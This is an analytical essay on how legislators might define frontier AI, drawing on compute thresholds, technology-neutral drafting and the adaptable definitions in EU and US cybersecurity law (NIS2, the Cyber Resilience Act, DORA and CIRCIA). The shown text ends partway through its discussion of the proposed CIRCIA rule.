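# Can the adaptable definitions of EU and US cybersecurity law be used to define frontier AI?

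## What must a definition of frontier AI do, and what makes one technology-neutral or adaptable?

Frontier AI is the usual name for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can write text, program computers and solve problems in many subjects, whereas most earlier AI did a single job. The European Union, California and New York have each passed laws that impose special duties on their developers. In the EU, developers must test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. Few people would impose the same duties on the maker of a spam filter, so each law needs a definition that separates the few models it covers from the rest.

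Defining frontier AI is harder than defining AI. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for legislative staff, traces the first definition of AI in a US federal statute to a defence act of 2018. That definition combines five overlapping descriptions and covers nearly any system that learns, plans or imitates human thought. Such breadth works for a drafter who wants to cover the whole field, but "frontier" refers only to the field's most advanced part, which keeps changing. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary today, even though the model itself has not changed.

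Most legislators have drawn the line with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: roughly, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For a language model, a common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens)

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 of the main US laws. A developer can do this sum before training starts, and that is the great attraction of the method. The EU had used a similar device before. As Cavello and colleagues note, its Digital Services Act picks out the largest online platforms by a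 count of 45 million users a month.

A fixed threshold becomes a problem as the technology changes. As chips get cheaper, ordinary models exceed the threshold and the definition becomes over-inclusive, meaning that it covers cases the law was not meant for. The definition can become under-inclusive at the same time, because better training methods let developers reach the same abilities with fewer operations.

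### Who writes the definition

Who can change a definition depends on whether it is in a statute or a regulation. Only the legislature can change a statutory definition. An agency, or in the EU the European Commission, writes a regulatory definition under a power that the statute grants. In *Defining “Frontier AI”*, Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023) describe how this usually works in the US: Congress defines a key term to set the limits of the agency's authority, and the agency then writes regulations concrete enough to tell companies whether they are covered. Congress can also expressly delegate the definition itself. Under the federal pesticide statute, a "pest" includes any organism that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency declares to be one.

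To make a binding definition, a US agency normally has to go through notice and comment. It publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, and then issues a final rule. Estimates for this process that Van Arsdale and Frazier collected from several agencies range from six months to more than four years, though a small change to a definition might take less.

The European Commission has two instruments, delegated acts and implementing acts. A delegated act amends or supplements non-essential parts of a law, and either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block it. An implementing act sets uniform conditions for applying a law without changing its text. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can change the compute threshold by delegated act, and it uses implementing acts to set the working arrangements for regulatory sandboxes, where companies test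 AI systems under supervision.

Cavello and colleagues write that Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies after the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. That seems too strong, because the decision did not stop Congress from expressly giving an agency the power to define a term, as it did with pests.

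### Ludvigsen's principle

Cybersecurity legislators had to deal with changing technology well before AI legislators did. In *Creating Cybersecurity Regulatory Mechanisms, as Seen Through EU and US Law*, Ludvigsen (2025) compares the two legal systems to help countries that have little cybersecurity law, using Cambodia as the example, and draws five principles from the comparison. The second is "Adaptable Definitions". The others are voluntary cooperation between companies and the state, regulators with real powers, official teams that respond to cyberattacks, and effective sanctions.

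The case for the second principle is that software and hardware change, so the rules should be able to change with them. Ludvigsen sees two existing ways to manage this. Legislators can write in very neutral terms, as in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (discussed in the paper as a proposal), which sets security requirements for products that connect to a network. Or they can write many detailed laws about particular technologies, as the US has done. Ludvigsen suggests a middle way, in which the legislature keeps improving the law and sunset clauses force a review of the regulated technology within a set period. Ludvigsen expects this to help when new kinds of encryption become widespread, or when large language models are used more widely in cybersecurity.

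Its one worked example is a US statute on post-quantum cryptography, encryption that a future quantum computer should not be able to break. The statute requires the White House budget office to issue guidance on moving government systems to such encryption. Each agency must keep an inventory of technology that is "vulnerable to decryption by quantum computers", and the guidance sets the criteria for what to list first.

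This example only loosely fits the idea of an adaptable definition, because Congress delegated guidance and criteria for an inventory rather than the meaning of a legal term. The closest thing to a definition in the passage is the phrase about vulnerability, which is technology-neutral in the ordinary sense because it covers any system with the weakness and names no product or algorithm. The example does show an approach that could suit other fields, in which the statute sets a functional test and the technical detail is kept somewhere easier to revise.

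Ludvigsen's whole argument takes up three short paragraphs and a quotation. It includes no record of how such definitions have fared and no test for telling a good one from a bad one. The paper mentions large language models once, as a tool in cybersecurity, and never mentions frontier AI. It borrows only a rule about properly qualified staff for regulators from the AI Act. The principle is therefore a suggestion from a neighbouring field, and whether it applies to frontier AI is an open question.

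Ludvigsen also conflates sunset clauses with review clauses. Strictly speaking, a sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, while a review clause only requires someone to look at the law again. The difference is large for frontier AI. If the legislature is deadlocked when the sunset date arrives, developers' duties disappear, whereas under a review clause they continue with an out-of-date definition.

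### Neutral and adaptable are separate properties

A technology-neutral definition is based on function, effect or harm and names no particular technology. An adaptable definition includes a way to change its content without a new statute. Ludvigsen treats neutral wording as an implicit form of adaptability, but it is clearer to keep the two apart. In *Structuring Techlaw*, a 2021 article on how law responds to new technology, Crootof and Ard separate the design of a rule, including how lawmakers can revise it, from its content, which can be more or less specific about technology.

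US copyright law is technology-neutral but not adaptable. It restricts unauthorised copying "by any method now known or later developed", which covers photocopiers, file-sharing sites and any later technology, but no agency has the power to change that wording. The Commission can adapt the EU's compute threshold by changing the number, but the threshold is not technology-neutral because it is tied to one way of building AI, training large models on large amounts of data. If a developer achieved the same abilities with little training, no plausible adjustment of the number would bring the resulting system within the definition.

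A definition can also be neither technology-neutral nor adaptable. In 2002 Congress ordered reports on the FBI's use of "the DCS 1000 program", an internet-monitoring tool, and of any later version of it. Once the FBI switched to a different product, the provision no longer covered anything.

Neutrality is a matter of degree. Crootof and Ard illustrate this with imaginary park rules that ban, in turn, the AK-47, guns, weapons, and any activity that might hurt others. Each rule is more neutral than the one before but harder to apply with certainty. They also warn against confusing neutrality with vagueness. A ban on noise above 50 decibels at night is precise and applies to any machine, while a duty to use leaf blowers courteously is vague and applies to only one. A legislator who defines frontier AI without reference to compute therefore does not have to use a vague phrase like "highly capable".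 A required score on a test of abilities would be precise and neutral, like the decibel limit, if somebody could build a reliable test.

### The dispute over neutrality

The usual argument for technology-neutral law is that it lasts, because the legislature doesn't have to pass a new act for each new device. It also treats products with the same effect in the same way, and it can leave engineers free to find their own solutions. Crootof and Ard give the example of Rwanda's rules for civilian drones, which set a safety result, such as stopping within a certain number of seconds, and let companies work out how to achieve it.

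The history of AI definitions also offers some support for this. After ChatGPT's release in 2022, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, revised its widely copied definition of an AI system to clearly cover models that generate text and images. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill first introduced in 2019, defined an "automated decision system" by its role in decisions about people, and Cavello and colleagues report that this wording needed no update. The comparison is suggestive, but Congress did not pass the 2019 bill, so no company had an incentive to challenge its wording in court.

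Even scholars sympathetic to technology neutrality put conditions on it. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, concludes that legislation should abstract away from particular technologies only as far as it still provides enough legal certainty. The right level of abstraction depends on the goal of the rule, how turbulent the technology is, how urgently people need certainty, and how much room there is for interpretation. For frontier AI these considerations conflict. The technology is about as turbulent as any that legislators have faced, which favours abstraction, but developers commit very large sums before they know what a model can do, which favours concrete rules. Koops would handle such conflicts with several levels of legislation and a mix of abstract and concrete rules, reviewed periodically, which is already close to an adaptable definition.

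Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, adds that people who recommend neutrality mean different things by it, and questions whether it achieves what legislators want. For instance, a rule may apply whatever technology a person uses, or it may apply to one technology however engineers build it. A definition of frontier AI could be neutral in the second sense but hardly in the first, since the law is about AI.

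The sharpest opponent of technology-neutral law is Paul Ohm, a US law professor who writes about surveillance. His central point, which Crootof and Ard take up, is that a law about a specific technology contains its own sunset. A statute about telephones stops applying when people move to the internet, so the legislature has to reconsider it once the facts have changed. This happened with the US statute on recording whom a person calls. Its phrase "numbers dialed" easily covered mobile phones as well as landlines but did not clearly cover the internet, and Congress amended the statute in 2001.

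Ohm argues that neutral wording lets a law expand beyond anything legislators considered. In 1994, Congress required telecommunications carriers to build networks that the police could tap with a lawful order. The hearings dealt almost entirely with digital telephone switches, but the text was general. In 2005, the Federal Communications Commission extended it to broadband and internet telephony, and a court upheld the extension. Whether the drafting succeeded depends on one's view of that result, but Ohm objects that Congress never debated whether to cover these services.

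Ohm's argument may apply only partly to frontier AI. Ohm can accept that a surveillance statute goes out of date because the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches, still applies. No comparable protection remains when a frontier AI statute goes out of date. Liability law mostly works after a harm has happened, while these statutes are meant to make developers act earlier. Ohm also worries that broad wording gives the executive more power to watch citizens, but this is less of a concern where the wording puts duties on a few large companies. The concern about hearings and evidence does apply, because a legislature that writes "any highly capable model" authorises rules for systems that no witness described to it.

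Copyright shows a different weakness of neutral wording, which is that its effect depends on who applies it. Greenberg (2016), in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, challenges the premise of the US Copyright Act that old and new technologies should receive equal treatment. A published reply, *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing*, accepts much of the criticism but blames some of the errors on courts that did not apply the neutral approach faithfully, which is little reassurance to a drafter. In 2014 the Supreme Court considered whether Aereo, a company that rented tiny antennas to people who wanted broadcast television over the internet, infringed copyright. As Crootof and Ard recount, the company compared its service to a home antenna and a recorder, the majority compared it to cable television, and the dissent compared it to a copy shop that hands out library cards.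 Aereo lost after it had already built its business, and a frontier developer under a purely functional definition would run the same kind of risk.

*Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (Ojanen, 2025), the most direct study of the question for AI, examines nine policy documents on the AI Act, including the Act itself. The Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, regulated uses of AI, such as in education or policing, and largely ignored how the systems worked. Officials described it as neutral and future-proof. But it did not properly accommodate ChatGPT and similar products, which came later and whose models have no single use. The legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models, with heavier duties above the compute threshold. France, Germany, Italy and industry groups objected that this two-tier approach broke with the Act's neutrality.

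Ojanen agrees that it partly did, and argues that this made the Act more durable, because without the specific provisions it would have been badly out of date from the start. Ojanen concludes that neutrality and durability are separate, and that what matters is whether a provision widens or narrows the law's reach as the technology develops.

The history supports the first half of that conclusion well, since a neutral text failed within two years and a specific one repaired it. The second half is weaker, because by that measure a definition that covered every computer program would be the most future-proof, when a definition should cover only the right things. Ojanen also concedes that the Act's durability is so far only potential, since it depends on enforcement, and points to a drawback that Ohm would recognise, which is that Parliament does not debate the Commission's changes by delegated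 act in the ordinary way.

*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* rejects the aim of future-proof rules altogether, arguing that rules built to last unchanged cannot govern a technology that keeps breaking the assumptions behind them. It proposes modular rules and "plural triggers", so that more than one kind of signal can set off a response. A definition that followed this approach would use several measures, so a model that one measure missed might still be covered by another.

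### Drafting methods

Legislators who want a definition to keep up have six main methods, and most statutes combine them.

- Open-ended terms. The statute names a function, an effect or a standard of reasonableness, and regulators and courts apply it to each new case. Nobody has to amend anything, but a company may learn the answer only through litigation.
- Delegated numbers. The legislature sets a figure and lets a regulator move it, as with the EU's compute threshold.
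- Amendable annexes. A list sits at the back of the law and a regulator can revise it. The Commission can add to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, although, as Ojanen points out, only within areas that are already on the list. The US programme for dangerous pathogens, which Van Arsdale and Frazier suggest as a model for AI, also works from a list of named agents.
- Designation. An authority decides that a particular model or company is covered. The power to declare an organism a pest comes close to this.
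- Reference to outside standards. The law borrows a definition that a technical body maintains. According to Van Arsdale and Frazier, Congress can adopt future editions in advance, as it did when it defined "drug" partly by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia. An agency has to name a specific edition, and its rule does not move when the standard does. For toy safety, Congress got round this by requiring the consumer safety agency to bring revisions of an industry standard into its rules.
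- Scheduled review. The statute fixes a date by which somebody must reconsider it. Under the AI Act the Commission has to assess every year whether the list of high-risk uses and the list of banned practices need amending. A review of this kind produces a recommendation, and somebody still has to act on it.

The US ban on breaking digital copy protection shows how the methods work together. The ban is general, but every three years officials consider requests to exempt particular kinds of work. Crootof and Ard count fourteen classes of exemption and report that many scholars think the process serves the public badly. The value of a built-in way to change a definition depends on how well the procedure works.

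### Five tests

A definition of frontier AI has to do several jobs that get in each other's way. Five questions bring out the conflicts.

1. Can a developer know in advance whether it is covered? It has to plan tests, staff and reporting before a training run, or at the latest before release. A compute threshold does well here. A relative definition, such as "comparable to the best models on the market", does badly, because a developer cannot see what its competitors are about to release.
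2. Does the definition catch the right cases? It should cover the models that could cause the harms the law is about, and leave the others alone. Compute only stands in for those harms, so precision on the first test can cost accuracy on this one.
3. Can somebody update it in time? A formal power to amend is not enough if the procedure takes three years and a generation of models lasts a few months.
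4. Will it survive a court challenge? The more freedom a regulator has to redraw the line, the easier the third test becomes and the more exposed the definition is to the claim that the legislature gave away a decision it should have made itself.
5. Is it hard to avoid? Crootof and Ard observe that rules about specific technologies encourage people to work around them. A developer facing a compute threshold could stop training just short of it. Under an open-ended term that trick fails, but the developer's lawyers can argue instead that the term never described their model.

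## How does EU cybersecurity law define the systems and incidents it covers?

EU cybersecurity law uses most of the drafting methods described above, and its main definitions are now old enough to have a short track record. The NIS2 Directive of 2022 covers organisations that provide important services, such as power companies and cloud providers. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers products, from baby monitors to operating systems. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks and other financial companies. All three combine broad statutory wording with detailed rules from the European Commission, but they differ greatly in how much control they give the Commission over who and what they cover.

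### NIS2: any computer system, but only listed sectors

NIS2's basic term is "network and information system", which means an electronic communications network, any device or group of connected devices that processes digital data automatically under a program, or the data that these store and transmit in order to work. This definition is very technology-neutral, and covers a phone, a hospital scanner and a data centre full of AI chips. The first NIS Directive, of 2016, used nearly the same words.

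Almost every organisation has a system that meets this broad definition, so NIS2 uses two other tests to decide which organisations have duties. The organisation must be of a type listed in one of two annexes, which cover 18 sectors, and it must be at least medium-sized. That usually means it has at least 50 staff, or a turnover and balance sheet that both exceed €10 million. The annexes list specific types of organisation, such as operators of hydrogen storage, so most companies can work out in advance whether they are covered.

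The directive also covers some small organisations, because size is sometimes a poor guide to importance. Companies that run the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses, have duties whatever their size. So does a small organisation in a listed sector if it is a country's only provider of an essential service, or if its failure could significantly affect public safety. National governments identify the organisations that meet either of these conditions, which is a form of designation. They had to list all covered organisations by April 2025 and must review the lists at least every two years.

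The Commission cannot amend the annexes to NIS2 by itself, so the directive's scope is defined purely by statute. The Commission's only power to adopt delegated acts under NIS2 concerns which organisations must use certified products, and that power runs for five years from January 2023. For the sectors and the size rule, the Commission only has to carry out a review by 17 October 2027 and every three years after that, and propose legislation "where necessary".

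### How "significant" became €500,000

Under NIS2, an incident is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of services that depend on network and information systems. The event can have any cause, including a flood in the server room or an attack by a hacker. An event that could have had such an effect but did not is a "near miss".

Organisations must report only significant incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of one, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe operational disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to other people. This wording will not go out of date, but it gives little help to an engineer who has to decide quickly whether a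 disruption is "severe".

The directive dealt with this by ordering the Commission to specify when an incident is significant for ten kinds of digital provider, including cloud services, search engines and social networks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) does this, and also covers trust services, such as providers of electronic signatures. For all of these companies, an incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower. The 5% threshold applies to companies with a turnover below €10 million, so a company with a turnover of €4 million must report an incident that could cost it more than €200,000. The largest cloud companies have a threshold of €500,000, which is a tiny fraction of their daily revenue.

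The regulation counts overtime, compensation to customers and lost revenue towards the financial loss, but not fines or insurance premiums. Two or more smaller incidents within six months count as one if they have the same apparent root cause and together exceed the financial limit, so a company cannot avoid reporting a persistent fault by treating each failure separately.

Each type of provider then has its own rules. A cloud service must report if it is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. It must also report if its availability is limited for more than an hour for over 5% of its EU users or over one million of them, whichever is smaller. The one-million threshold therefore applies only to services with more than 20 million EU users. A DNS provider must report if its average response time exceeds ten seconds for more than an hour.

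The regulation still relies on judgement for some incidents. Suspected malicious access is significant if it "is capable of causing severe operational disruption", which repeats the statutory phrase that the regulation was meant to make precise. The European Commission gives the example of an attacker who gets into a network and waits, planning to disrupt it later. Thresholds based on minutes or users would miss this case because no disruption has happened yet. It is therefore sensible to use figures for common events and an open-ended term for dangerous ones that the figures miss.

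Providers had seen drafts of the regulation, but they had no final definition before their duties were due to begin. The Commission adopted the regulation on 17 October 2024, the last day the directive allowed and 21 months after NIS2 entered into force. It published the regulation on 18 October, the day national NIS2 laws were supposed to start applying. Organisations outside the listed digital types, such as hospitals and power companies, still have only the statutory wording and whatever their national authorities add to it. The Commission may set figures for them too, but the directive does not require it to.

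### The Cyber Resilience Act: a wide base and adjustable lists

The Cyber Resilience Act (text on EUR-Lex) instead covers any "product with digital elements", meaning a software or hardware product together with its "remote data processing solutions". These are online functions that the product needs to do one of its jobs and that the manufacturer designs, or has designed under its responsibility. The Act applies if the product's intended or reasonably foreseeable use includes a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. It exempts products made exclusively for defence and some goods that have their own EU rules, including medical devices and cars.

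The Commission cannot widen this basic definition, but it can adopt a delegated act to limit how the law applies to certain products, or exclude them, if other EU rules give at least the same protection. It has broader power over the lists of products that need stricter checks. Annex III lists 19 categories of "important" products in class I, such as browsers, routers and smart locks, and four in class II, such as firewalls. Annex IV lists three categories of "critical" products, including smartcards.

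By delegated act, the Commission can add a category to Annex III and define it, move a category between the classes, or withdraw one. The Act tells it what to consider. A category belongs in Annex III if it meets at least one of two criteria:

- the product mainly performs functions that are critical to the security of other products, networks or services, such as controlling access or detecting intruders;
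- the product performs a function, such as network management, that could disrupt or damage a large number of other products or harm users' health or safety.

For Annex IV, the Commission must also find either that essential organisations under NIS2 depend critically on the category or that incidents could seriously disrupt critical supply chains across the EU. It must first assess the market impact. Manufacturers normally get at least 12 months to adjust to a new Annex III category and six months for a change to Annex IV, but the Commission can shorten both periods in urgent cases.

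Unlike the annexes of NIS2, these can be amended, and the criteria make the power to amend them legally safer. That power can reach only non-essential parts of a law, so a new category is easier to defend when the legislature has stated what such categories have in common. The power's effect is also limited. Removing a product from Annex III changes only how the manufacturer proves compliance, since the product is still covered by the Act and must meet the same security requirements.

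### A password manager under the Act

A password manager is a program that creates and stores a user's passwords. Its maker has to answer several questions in turn to find out how the Act applies to the program.

The first question is whether the password manager is a product with digital elements. It qualifies because it is software that normally exchanges data with a browser or the user's other devices. If the maker runs a server that synchronises passwords, the server counts as part of the product, because one of the product's functions would fail without it. The Act covers free products too, if they are supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

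The maker then checks the lists, where "password managers" is the third category in class I. The annex gives only the name. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) describes password managers as products that store passwords on a device or a remote server, including functions such as generating and sharing them. Its examples, which are expressly non-exhaustive, include browser extensions, company-wide systems and hardware devices.

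Whether a product falls into a listed class depends on its core functionality. A smartphone usually contains a password manager, but storing passwords is not its core function, so the password manager does not put the phone in class I. Similarly, a news app with an embedded browser does not count as a browser, and an operating system that comes with a calculator is still an operating system. This keeps the lists from covering every product with a listed component. However, the same password software faces stricter checks when a company sells it separately than when it is part of a phone, though the phone maker must still consider the software's security.

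Products in class I face a stricter assessment. The maker can assess its own product only if it fully applies a recognised European standard, an official common specification or a suitable certification scheme. Otherwise, an independent body must assess it. The relevant standard, *EN 304 618 Password managers* (2026), from the European telecommunications standards institute (ETSI), was still a draft for public comment in June 2026. The first European standard to support the Act appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, which leaves about a year to publish the remaining standards.

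Some duties already apply. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). If the maker learns that attackers are using a flaw in its password manager, it must send an early warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available.

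An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect "sensitive or important data or functions", or if it could lead to malicious code running in the product or on a user's system. The definition sets no minimum loss or number of affected users. Because everything in a password manager is sensitive, nearly any real breach of one would qualify, even if it affected a single customer. The Commission may specify the format and procedure for these reports, but the Act does not expressly empower it to set numerical thresholds for "severe" like those it set for NIS2.

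A smart lock is classified the same way, but its category can depend on where it is used. One class I category covers remotely controllable products that protect consumers' physical security "in a residential setting". The same lock on an office door would fall outside that category, but it might count as an identity management system, a category that includes products controlling access to physical locations. Both categories are in class I, so the result would probably be the same, but a few words in a technical description can change which category applies.

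Those descriptions can also bring new technology within an existing category. The Act lists "standalone and embedded browsers", which the European Commission described by their function of letting people reach and use web content. The Commission then named browsers with built-in AI agents as an example, without any amendment to the Act. For the tamper-resistance of chips, it used another method from the earlier list, borrowing numbered levels from the Common Criteria, an international standard for security testing.

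### DORA's scoring method

DORA takes a third approach to incidents. It describes a major incident as one with a high adverse impact on systems that support a financial company's critical or important functions, and lists the criteria for judging this: clients and transactions affected, duration, geographical spread, data losses, the importance of the services, and economic cost. The EU's financial supervisors draft the thresholds, and the Commission adopts them as a delegated act.

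Under the Commission's delegated regulation of March 2024, an incident is major if it affects critical services and either involves malicious access that may lead to data loss or passes at least two other thresholds. These thresholds include effects on more than 10% or 100,000 of the service's clients, two hours of downtime for a critical function, and costs above €100,000. A three-hour payment outage at a bank is therefore major if it affects 150,000 customers, but may not be if it affects only a few.

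DORA requires a combination of criteria, so one badly chosen figure decides the outcome less often. Under the NIS2 rules for cloud providers, any single criterion is enough. These rules are easier to apply quickly but probably produce more reports about minor events.

### What is fixed and what can move

The table shows how each law divides the work. The time to the first detailed rule runs from the date the statute entered into force.

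| Definition | Fixed in the statute | What the Commission can change | Instrument | Time to first detailed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2: covered organisations | Sector annexes, size rule and exceptions | Nothing; it can only propose a new law | Legislative proposal | None required |
| NIS2: significant incident | "Severe operational disruption", "financial loss", "considerable" damage | Figures and cases for each type of provider | Implementing act | 21 months |
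| Cyber Resilience Act: product with digital elements | The definition and the data-connection test | Limits or exclusions where other EU rules protect equally well | Delegated act | None required |
| Cyber Resilience Act: important and critical products | Criteria for listing and the core-functionality test | Categories in Annexes III and IV | Delegated act | Initial lists are in the statute |
| Cyber Resilience Act: meaning of each category | Category names | Technical descriptions | Implementing act | Just under 12 months |
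| Cyber Resilience Act: severe incident | The two-part definition | Format and procedure of reports only | Implementing act | None required |
| DORA: major incident | "High adverse impact" and the criteria | Threshold for each criterion | Delegated act, drafted by financial supervisors | 14 months |

The Commission adopted the technical descriptions of products, which run to eleven pages, on 28 November 2025, 13 days before its deadline. Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law, dates the public draft to 13 March 2025, with comments open until 10 April. Adoption came more than seven months after the consultation closed.

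### Difficulties in practice

The main problem with NIS2 has been that it is a directive, which each member state has to write into its own law. Ludvigsen describes the implementation of its 2016 predecessor as fragmented and lacklustre. That directive left governments to identify most covered organisations, and the common size rule in NIS2 was meant to make coverage more consistent between countries.

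Most member states also missed the 17 October 2024 deadline for passing laws to implement the new directive. The following month the Commission opened infringement proceedings against 23 of the 27, and in May 2025 it sent formal warnings to 19 that had still not reported full implementation. Germany's law took effect only in December 2025. Until a country's law took effect, a company there could meet every test in the directive and have no enforceable duties under it.

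NIS2 deliberately allows some differences between member states. It sets a minimum, so governments can demand more, and they can choose whether to include local authorities and educational institutions. A university may therefore have duties in one country but not in another. The figures for significant incidents apply directly in every member state because they are in a regulation, but the Commission calls them exhaustive only "without prejudice" to the states' right to go further. A frontier developer that offers one model across the EU would find such differences hard to manage, which is a good reason to put any definition of frontier AI in a regulation, as the AI Act does.

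The Cyber Resilience Act avoids the problem of national versions, but people disagree about what its basic term covers. The European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026), the minutes of a June 2026 meeting, records many open questions. One was "who is placing what" on the market. Another was whether the law should treat each copy of a product separately, which makes more sense for a lock than for downloaded software. Members also asked, three months before the reporting duties began, how those duties would apply to older products and to products at the end of their life.

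Remote data processing is another difficult area, important enough to have its own workshop. The definition covers a server that supports a product, but a service used only through a website may have no product for the server to support. A password manager with an app clearly falls under the Act, but it is much less clear whether one that existed only as a website would. Many AI models are available only through a website, so a definition based on products would be an awkward starting point for them.

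The Commission has answered such questions mostly with guidance. In December 2025 it published a set of frequently asked questions, which it calls a "living document". An open-source industry group maintains a copy, the ORC Working Group's *Official FAQs*, which had reached version 1.2 by 16 January 2026. The Commission put longer guidance out for consultation in March 2026. EUbusiness' *Brussels issues guidance to support businesses' implementation of EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reported its release on 27 July, and InfoEUROPA's *Orientaciones sobre la aplicación del Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia* (2026) records its publication in the EU's Official Journal on 17 November.

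Guidance is the fastest way to adapt a definition, and in practice it may matter more than the formal powers. But it cannot change the law, and a court may read the statute differently. The European Commission says its guidance and its FAQs have in principle equal authority, so a manufacturer that wants certainty has several documents to follow, none of which binds a court.

Amending NIS2 itself is slower. Only the legislature can change the annexes and the size rule, so even modest corrections to the directive's scope have to go through the full legislative procedure. In January 2026 the Commission proposed targeted changes to clarify that scope and reduce the burden on smaller companies, partly through a new category for companies just above medium size. At the same time it proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act, the EU law on security certification. The June minutes still describe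 that revision as a proposal.

### Have the powers changed anything?

By mid-2026, the Commission had not used a delegated power to change the scope of either NIS2 or the Cyber Resilience Act after the first rules. NIS2 gives it no such power. The Cyber Resilience Act lets it change the product lists, but the official consolidated text showed no amendment in May 2026, and the minutes from June mention no plan for one. The Commission had also not revised the NIS2 incident figures by July 2026.

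The Commission has used other powers. In December 2025 it adopted a delegated act under the Cyber Resilience Act on when authorities may delay passing on a report, and neither Parliament nor the Council objected. In the same month, a regulation amended the January 2024 detailed rules of the EU's main product certification scheme. So the Commission does maintain technical rules once they exist, but these changes affected procedures and testing and did not change who or what is covered.

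The lack of revisions to the product lists should not count as a failure, because there has been little reason to revise them. The Commission has had power over the lists only since December 2024, and the requirements that depend on them do not apply until the end of 2027. The record so far shows that the Commission can write a first set of detailed definitions roughly on time when the statute sets a deadline. Advocates of adaptable definitions might also want evidence that it will reopen a definition when technology changes, which the record does not yet provide.

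Frontier AI has already provided a partial test. The June minutes report serious concern about AI models with advanced abilities to find and exploit software flaws. In response, the Commission was preparing an action plan that would build on existing laws, including NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. The minutes mention no change to the product lists. That may well be the right choice, since better tools for attackers do not necessarily change which products are important.

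Adding a category to Annex III would be slow compared with the pace of AI development. The technical descriptions took about eight and a half months to go from public draft to adoption. If a new category took as long, Parliament and the Council would then normally have two months to object, which either could extend by two more, and manufacturers would usually get a year to prepare. The stricter checks would therefore begin about two years after the first draft, unless the Commission could justify a shorter transition on grounds of urgency.

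## How does US cybersecurity law define the systems and incidents it covers?

The United States has no single equivalent of NIS2. Its cybersecurity law consists of many statutes, agency rules and executive orders, each written for its own purpose. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) comes closest to a general law. It is also the most useful US case for frontier AI, because Congress wrote the duties but left an agency to finish the two definitions that determine who has them and when. In November 2026, more than four and a half years after the Act was passed, the agency still had no final rule in force, and no private company had to report anything under the Act.

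### What Congress fixed and what it delegated

Under CIRCIA, a "covered entity" must report a "covered cyber incident" within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security.

Congress defined both terms only in part. A covered entity must be "in a critical infrastructure sector", which refers to a list of 16 sectors in a presidential directive of 2013, and it must also meet a definition that CISA sets by regulation. Congress told CISA to describe clearly the types of organisation it covers, and to base the description on three factors:

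- what disruption of such an organisation could do to national security, the economy or public health;
- how likely attackers are to target it;
- how far an attack on it would help someone disrupt critical infrastructure.

Congress kept tighter control over which incidents are covered. A covered incident must be "substantial", and the Act lists the least serious effects that can count. CISA accepts that it may raise this threshold but not lower it, so it can only reduce the number of incidents companies must report. Congress also excluded near misses, whereas NIS2 requires reports of some incidents that could cause serious harm but have not yet done so. A limit that lets a regulator narrow a definition but not expand it would be a poor fit for frontier AI, where the regulator may need to add new kinds of model as well as remove old ones.

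The reference to the presidential directive has also caused problems. The directive names the 16 sectors without saying who belongs to them, so CISA looked to the plans that government and industry had written for each sector around 2015. Those plans are extremely broad. The food and agriculture plan includes about 935,000 restaurants and 2.1 million farms, and the health plan includes funeral homes. Borrowing a definition from an outside document makes a law adaptable only if somebody maintains the document. The sectors were supposed to update their plans every four years, but by 2024 none had. On 30 April 2024, President Biden replaced the directive with a new memorandum that kept the same sectors, but the statute continued to cite the old directive.

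### Who would have to report

On 4 April 2024, CISA published a proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements*. It would require an organisation in one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors to report cyber incidents if it is large enough or meets one of the criteria written for particular sectors.

The size test uses the Small Business Administration's (SBA) limits for small businesses, which vary across more than 1,000 industries, from 100 to 1,500 employees or from $2.25 million to $47 million in annual revenue. Any entity above the limit for its industry would be covered. The SBA reviews the limits every five years, and companies would follow its current regulations or "any successor thereto", so the reach of the reporting duty would change without any action by CISA. This makes the definition adaptable, but the SBA sets the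 limits mainly to decide who can get government contracts and other help reserved for small firms, and it has no reason to consider cyberattacks when it changes them.

The sector criteria bring in smaller organisations that matter more than their size suggests, such as makers of certain medical devices. Meeting a criterion brings in the whole company, so if only five of a firm's 20 chemical sites meet it, the firm must still report a substantial incident at any of the 20. For chemicals, CISA took its criterion from a federal anti-terrorism programme whose legal authority Congress had already allowed to expire. CISA expected Congress to renew the programme, but proposed a fallback based on an environmental safety programme in case it did not.

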